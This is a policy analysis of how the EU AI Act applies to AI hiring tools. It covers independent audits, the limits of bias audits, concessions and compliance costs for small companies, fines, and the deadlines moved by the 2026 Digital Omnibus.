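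Most private employers do not have to carry out the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which describes how an organisation will use a system, who may suffer harm, and what the organisation will do if harm occurs. For hiring tools, the duty applies only to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services. A city council would have to assess the CV ranker before using it and notify the authorities of the result, while a supermarket chain would not, even if it screened many more people. A rejected applicant has as much at stake in either case. The supermarket may still need a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR, which would cover some of the same risks.

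### The argument for combined audits

*The argument for holistic AI audits* starts with two laws that require independent audits. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly outcome audit, which checks a hiring tool's results. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo governance audits, which examine their procedures and controls. Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley argue that each kind of audit can miss a problem that the other would reveal.

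In their example for outcome audits, an employer changes scores afterwards to make unequal results look balanced. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the ranker recommends 80 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 40% and 20%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.5. Under US guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. The employer then adds points to every woman's score until the ranker recommends 60 men and 60 women. The ratio is now 1, and an auditor who sees only the results finds nothing wrong. Yet the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids changing scores on the basis of sex or race. The legal analysis would differ in Europe, but an auditor would still need to know how the employer produced the scores.

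A governance audit can fail in the opposite way. An employer might require a recruiter to approve every rejection and keep perfect records of the approvals. It would pass an audit of its procedures even if recruiters approved each rejection within seconds and the safeguard helped nobody. Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley conclude that the most effective audits would examine procedures and results together. They also want auditors to have extensive access to the model and its documentation, because without it even a combined audit could miss the changed scores.

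The 2024 paper on bias audit laws further supports this argument. A developer can alter the training data instead of the scores, for example by relabelling some rejected women as successful and some successful men as rejected. Hilliard and colleagues think an outcome audit would be unlikely to detect this, and they conclude that examining outcomes alone is not enough to prevent bias elsewhere in a tool.

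They also show that an outcome audit can misrepresent outcomes. For tools that produce scores, New York's rules count everyone above the median as having passed, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Hilliard and colleagues cite a study of real recruitment data by Filippi and colleagues. With the company's own cut-off, pass rates were lower for Black candidates and for those of two or more ethnicities. With the median, only the difference for Black candidates appeared, and with the mean, neither did. The law also does not require comparisons by age or disability, and a tool does not have to achieve any particular result to pass.

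The case for combined audits is therefore convincing about what auditors can detect, but it does not show how often employers secretly adjust scores, or whether combined audits reduce discrimination enough to justify their cost. Neither publication tests a combined audit against a simpler one.

### How far this goes beyond the AI Act

The AI Act does not require independent audits of hiring tools, so the proposal goes further than the law. The Act already covers much of the content of a combined audit, since vendors must test their tools for bias and check their own procedures. Unlike New York's law, it does not give employers a general duty to publish selection rates from actual use.

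An outside audit that compares results across ethnic groups could be difficult to arrange in the EU. A provider that relies on Article 4a may not give other parties access to the sensitive data, and it is unclear whether an auditor working on the provider's behalf would count as another party. The auditor could instead ask the provider to run the tests and hand over only the totals, but the audit would then depend partly on the provider's work.

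Cost is a further objection. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that an employer in New York might find it cheaper to risk a fine than pay for an audit. They cite research in which fewer than 20 of 391 employers had posted an audit report, although many of the others may have fallen outside the law's narrow definition. A more extensive audit would cost more and expose more trade secrets. Vendors can spread the expense by commissioning one audit for many customers, as New York allows. A shared audit works well for checking the model but less well for checking how each employer uses it.

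New York's auditors may not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and may not have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. They need no particular qualification. The AI Act is stricter about notified bodies, which must have suitable expertise and may not offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence. Under those rules, a company that helps a vendor comply could not credibly certify the same vendor's system. In both arrangements, however, the company being examined normally chooses and pays the examiner, which gives the examiner a reason to keep it happy.

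The 2024 paper lists Holistic AI as an affiliation for all four authors, but its disclosure statement reports no potential conflict of interest. The statement should have disclosed that the company sells the kind of audit the paper discusses. The example of the changed scores is sound regardless of who presents it. The company's interest matters more for the claim that comprehensive audits offer the best protection, which has weaker evidence behind it.

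In 2023, Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley favoured combined audits partly because they expected them to help companies comply with the AI Liability Directive, a proposal to make it easier to claim damages for harm caused by AI. That reason no longer applies. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. A separate directive on defective products covers software, and Jacobs and colleagues warn that a CE marking does not protect a company from liability under it. But people cannot claim compensation under that directive for discrimination alone, so a rejected applicant would normally have to rely on equality or data protection law.

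The Commission could still require outside assessment of hiring tools without a new act of Parliament and Council. Article 43(6) lets it extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to employment and the other areas that now use internal control. It must first consider how well internal control protects people and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Hiring tools will not have to undergo internal control until December 2027, so evidence on how well it works for them will not be available for some time.

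## Small companies, compliance costs and deadlines

The AI Act does not exempt small companies. A vendor with 40 employees that sells a CV-ranking tool must meet the same basic requirements as a multinational, although it gets some help and faces lower fines. *What Considerations Have Been Made for SMEs Under the EU AI Act?*, the Holistic AI article in Gulley's contributor list, describes that help and estimates the cost of compliance.

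The article is undated but appears to date from between June 2023 and early 2024, because it describes impact assessment rules from Parliament's June 2023 text and places the Act in the final stages of lawmaking. The EU has since changed several of the concessions the article describes, first in the final negotiations and again in the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 regulation that amended the Act.

### What small companies get

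An SME has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The Digital Omnibus extended some of the concessions to "small mid-caps", companies that exceed these limits but have fewer than 750 employees.

The article is right that small companies have to comply, though some details have changed since it was written. Accountancy Europe (2025), which represents the accounting profession, tells its members that the Act's scope does not distinguish between large and small companies.

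| Subject | Draft described in the article | Act as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandboxes | Free priority access for eligible SMEs | The same, but authorities may recover exceptional costs |
| Technical documentation | Any equivalent documents, if the national authority approves them | The required content in simplified form, on a Commission template |
| Fees for outside assessment | Lower for smaller companies | The same |
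| Guidance | Dedicated channels and training | The same |
| Consultation in impact assessments | SMEs exempt | No duty to consult for companies of any size |

The final rule on documentation gives small companies less freedom than the article suggests. An SME that wants to simplify its documentation must use the Commission's form, although it no longer needs an authority's approval. A vendor that has prepared its own equivalent documents would have to transfer their content to the form or supply the full documentation.

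Parliament's text required organisations using high-risk systems to involve representatives of affected groups in their impact assessments, but exempted SMEs. The final Article 27 dropped this duty, and the exemption went with it. The preamble only suggests involving these groups where appropriate. Small companies are not exempt from the assessment itself. For example, a ten-person company that provides social housing as a public service would have to carry one out before using a high-risk hiring tool.

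Lower assessment fees do little for vendors of hiring tools, which assess their own products instead of paying an outside assessor. A change made after the article was published is more useful to them. The 2024 Act allowed only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten employees, to simplify parts of their quality management system. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, extends this option to all SMEs that have no partner or linked enterprises. The 40-person vendor would normally lose the option if another company owned a quarter or more of it.

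### How sandboxes work

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised environment in which a company can develop and test an AI system for a limited time before selling it. The company and the authority first agree on a plan. For example, the vendor of a tool that ranks CVs might plan to compare its scores for men and women at three employers, and ask the authority whether its tests are adequate. This would show the authority how such tools work and help the vendor find problems before they reached customers.

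Holistic AI's *Regulatory Sandboxes and The EU AI Act* explains that participants do not face fines under the Act if they follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. They remain liable for harm to other people. If the CV ranker unlawfully rejected a real applicant during a test, the applicant could still bring a claim.

Each member state must have a sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline and only four months before the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools. A vendor in a country that waits until the last day would have little time to test a product, correct it and finish its documentation. Some countries started sooner. Spain, for example, announced a pilot with a budget of €4.3 million, planned to begin in October 2022. Applicants with priority access must still meet the selection criteria, so they are not guaranteed a place.

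The Commission's AI Office may open an EU-wide sandbox, but only for systems it supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. A small vendor that builds a CV summariser on another company's language model would normally have to use a national sandbox.

### Where the cost estimates come from

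According to Holistic AI, each high-risk system will cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance and €3,500 to €7,500 to assess, a total of €9,500 to €14,500. A quality management system could cost up to €400,000 more. The company also writes that compliance could add 17% to spending on AI in the EU.

These figures come from the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, which estimated compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The article's minimum for assessment is therefore €500 too high.

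The larger figures come from a study that Andrea Renda and colleagues prepared for the Commission. They estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The first year would therefore cost at most €401,400, which explains the article's figure of €400,000.

Renda and colleagues reached 17% by adding the yearly costs of meeting the requirements on data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The total was €29,277 per system, or about 17% of €170,000. This figure is for a high-risk system whose developer does none of the required work already, so the article is wrong to imply that it applies to all AI spending in the EU. Ireland's Department of Enterprise points out that the Commission's 2021 analysis found that most SMEs would be unaffected, because the obligations concerned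 only high-risk uses. A vendor that added the 17% to the €6,000 to €7,000 would count much of the same work twice.

The 17% figure soon became controversial. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers from the original study replied that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems and only to companies starting from nothing. They were right about what their figure measured, but how much companies would pay depends on how much testing and documentation they already do, which varies widely. The Holistic AI article acknowledges that companies with adaptable practices would probably pay less.

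A later study by the consultancy Intellera put the compliance costs for a small provider at between €229,444 and about €4 million, depending on the method, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. The highest figure comes from assuming that compliance costs are directly proportional to the value of the AI market. Another scenario gives €301,200, or €229,444 if the provider uses publicly supported innovation hubs and testing facilities. The highest estimate is hard to believe, because few small vendors could pay that much and stay in business. The lower two are similar to the 2021 estimates for a company that needs a new quality management system.

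### A vendor with three products

Suppose a vendor has 40 employees, a turnover of €6 million and three high-risk hiring products. The article's figures give the following costs.

| Situation | Cost | Share of annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor already has a suitable quality management system | €28,500 to €43,500 | 0.5% to 0.7% |
| The vendor needs a new one, at €400,000 | €428,500 to €443,500 | 7.1% to 7.4% |

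The vendor needs only one quality management system for all three products, and that system accounts for at least 90% of the total cost in the second case. Maintaining it would cost €71,400 in each later year, or 1.2% of turnover. The new option to simplify the system could therefore save the vendor more than any of the concessions in the article. The saving depends on which parts the Commission allows SMEs to simplify.

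The estimates are rough because they are based on 2021 prices and a draft of the law, and they treat the three products as separate projects. If all three used the same model and training data, the vendor could reuse much of its testing and documentation.

### The maximum fine

For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for an SME. The vendor's maximum is therefore €180,000, which is 3% of its turnover. Giving the authorities misleading information could cost it up to 1% of turnover, or €60,000. For a prohibited practice, such as unlawful emotion recognition at work, the maximum would be 7%, or €420,000.

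The fine for a high-risk breach could thus be less than half the cost of a new quality management system. Ignoring the rules to save money would still be risky, because the authorities can also order a vendor to correct a product or withdraw it from the market. If the three products bring in most of the vendor's €6 million, losing even one could cost far more than the fine.

Holistic AI writes in its guide to the Act that the lower maximum now also applies to small mid-caps. This is true for high-risk breaches and misleading information, but not for prohibited practices. A mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that sold a banned system could still be fined up to €35 million, although 7% of its turnover is only €7 million.

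### Why the EU moved the deadlines

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied to hiring tools. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, dates the adoption to 29 May, but the Official Journal gives the June dates.

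| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices and AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but 2 December 2026 for the new bans on sexual images |
| General-purpose models, governance and penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but 2 December 2026 for marking the output of generative systems already on the market |
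| National sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems in Annex III, including hiring tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards and official guidance were late, and many member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. Applying the rules before these were in place would have made compliance more expensive. The Commission had originally proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards and other support. The final version has fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but will not move if the standards are late again.

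More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions warned in November 2025 that the EU's plans to simplify its digital laws, including the Omnibus, would weaken people's rights. The delay leaves job applicants with less protection, since someone whom a biased tool rejects in early 2027 cannot count on the vendor having done the tests that the AI Act will require.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU changed too little. Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly gave the EU more time. That criticism is largely true for hiring tools, whose technical requirements have barely changed. It is less true for small vendors, which can now simplify their quality management, and for makers of machinery, whose products the Omnibus moved to a separate law.

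### Products already on the market

Under Article 111, the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the new deadline of 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The Omnibus clarified that this exemption covers a system's type and model, so a vendor that sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling identical copies afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

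If the vendor's three products were already on sale and stayed the same, the vendor might not have to pay any of the costs in the table above for some time. But few software companies can leave a product unchanged for years, and a new model or scoring method could be a significant change. The rule also gives vendors a reason to release products shortly before the deadline and then avoid improving them, which would be bad for applicants if the improvements would have made the tools fairer.

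### Was it good advice to start early?

The Holistic AI article advises small companies to start early to spread the costs and avoid a last-minute rush. Holistic AI sells compliance products, so it gained from this advice whether or not the deadlines were postponed. The advice suited some kinds of work better than others.

A vendor that built a full quality management system in time for August 2026 finished it 16 months before it needed to. At €71,400 a year, maintaining the system over that period would cost about €95,000. The vendor would also have built it before the EU extended the simplified rules to all SMEs, and without the Act's first harmonised standard, which covers quality management. European Parliament Research reports that the standard appeared in October 2026. Makers of AI-enabled machinery had a similar problem. Much of their technical work will probably remain useful, because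 the Commission must add comparable requirements to the machinery rules, but they may have to redo the paperwork.

Bathke (2023), in *What does the EU's AI Act mean for Europe's SMEs?*, reported that smaller companies in particular faced legal uncertainty. In October 2024, less than three months after the Act entered into force, the Polish MEP Piotr Müller asked the Commission whether it was considering relief for start-ups (*AI Act implementation relief*, Müller, 2024). His question did not guarantee relief, but it gave small companies a reason to postpone the most expensive work.

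Starting early may also help a small company win business. In their Harvard Business Review article *How SMEs Can Prepare for the EU's AI Regulations*, Küsters and Waber (2025) argued that complex regulation gives small and medium-sized businesses opportunities to beat competitors on compliance. A vendor that can show a large employer its bias tests may well win a contract over one that cannot. This works only if customers care about the tests, so it is little help to a vendor whose customers choose mainly on price.

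Gulley's earlier advice remains more useful. In a May 2023 post for OECD.AI, Kachra, Hilliard, Gulley and Wilson argued that businesses using AI should adopt a risk management framework, a set of procedures for finding and reducing the harm a system could do. A company could follow this advice without knowing the Act's final text or deadlines. Doing so would also help a vendor prepare for Article 9, but a general framework is not enough for compliance. A company may use one mainly to protect its own money and reputation, whereas Article 9 concerns harm to people.

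For the 40-person vendor, the most useful early work is to decide which of its products are high-risk, test them for bias and keep records of the results. It can start testing now, because Article 4a already applies. It should also check which rules are already in force, because the Omnibus is not a broad pause, as the National Law Review cautioned. A chatbot that interviews applicants, for example, has been subject to the transparency rule for chatbots since August 2026.

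The vendor can reasonably wait longer before it pays for a complete quality management system, especially if it expects to use the simplified rules. However, it cannot put off all the work until the Commission issues its guidance on monitoring products after sale. That guidance is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the deadline, and setting up a quality management system could easily take more than three months.
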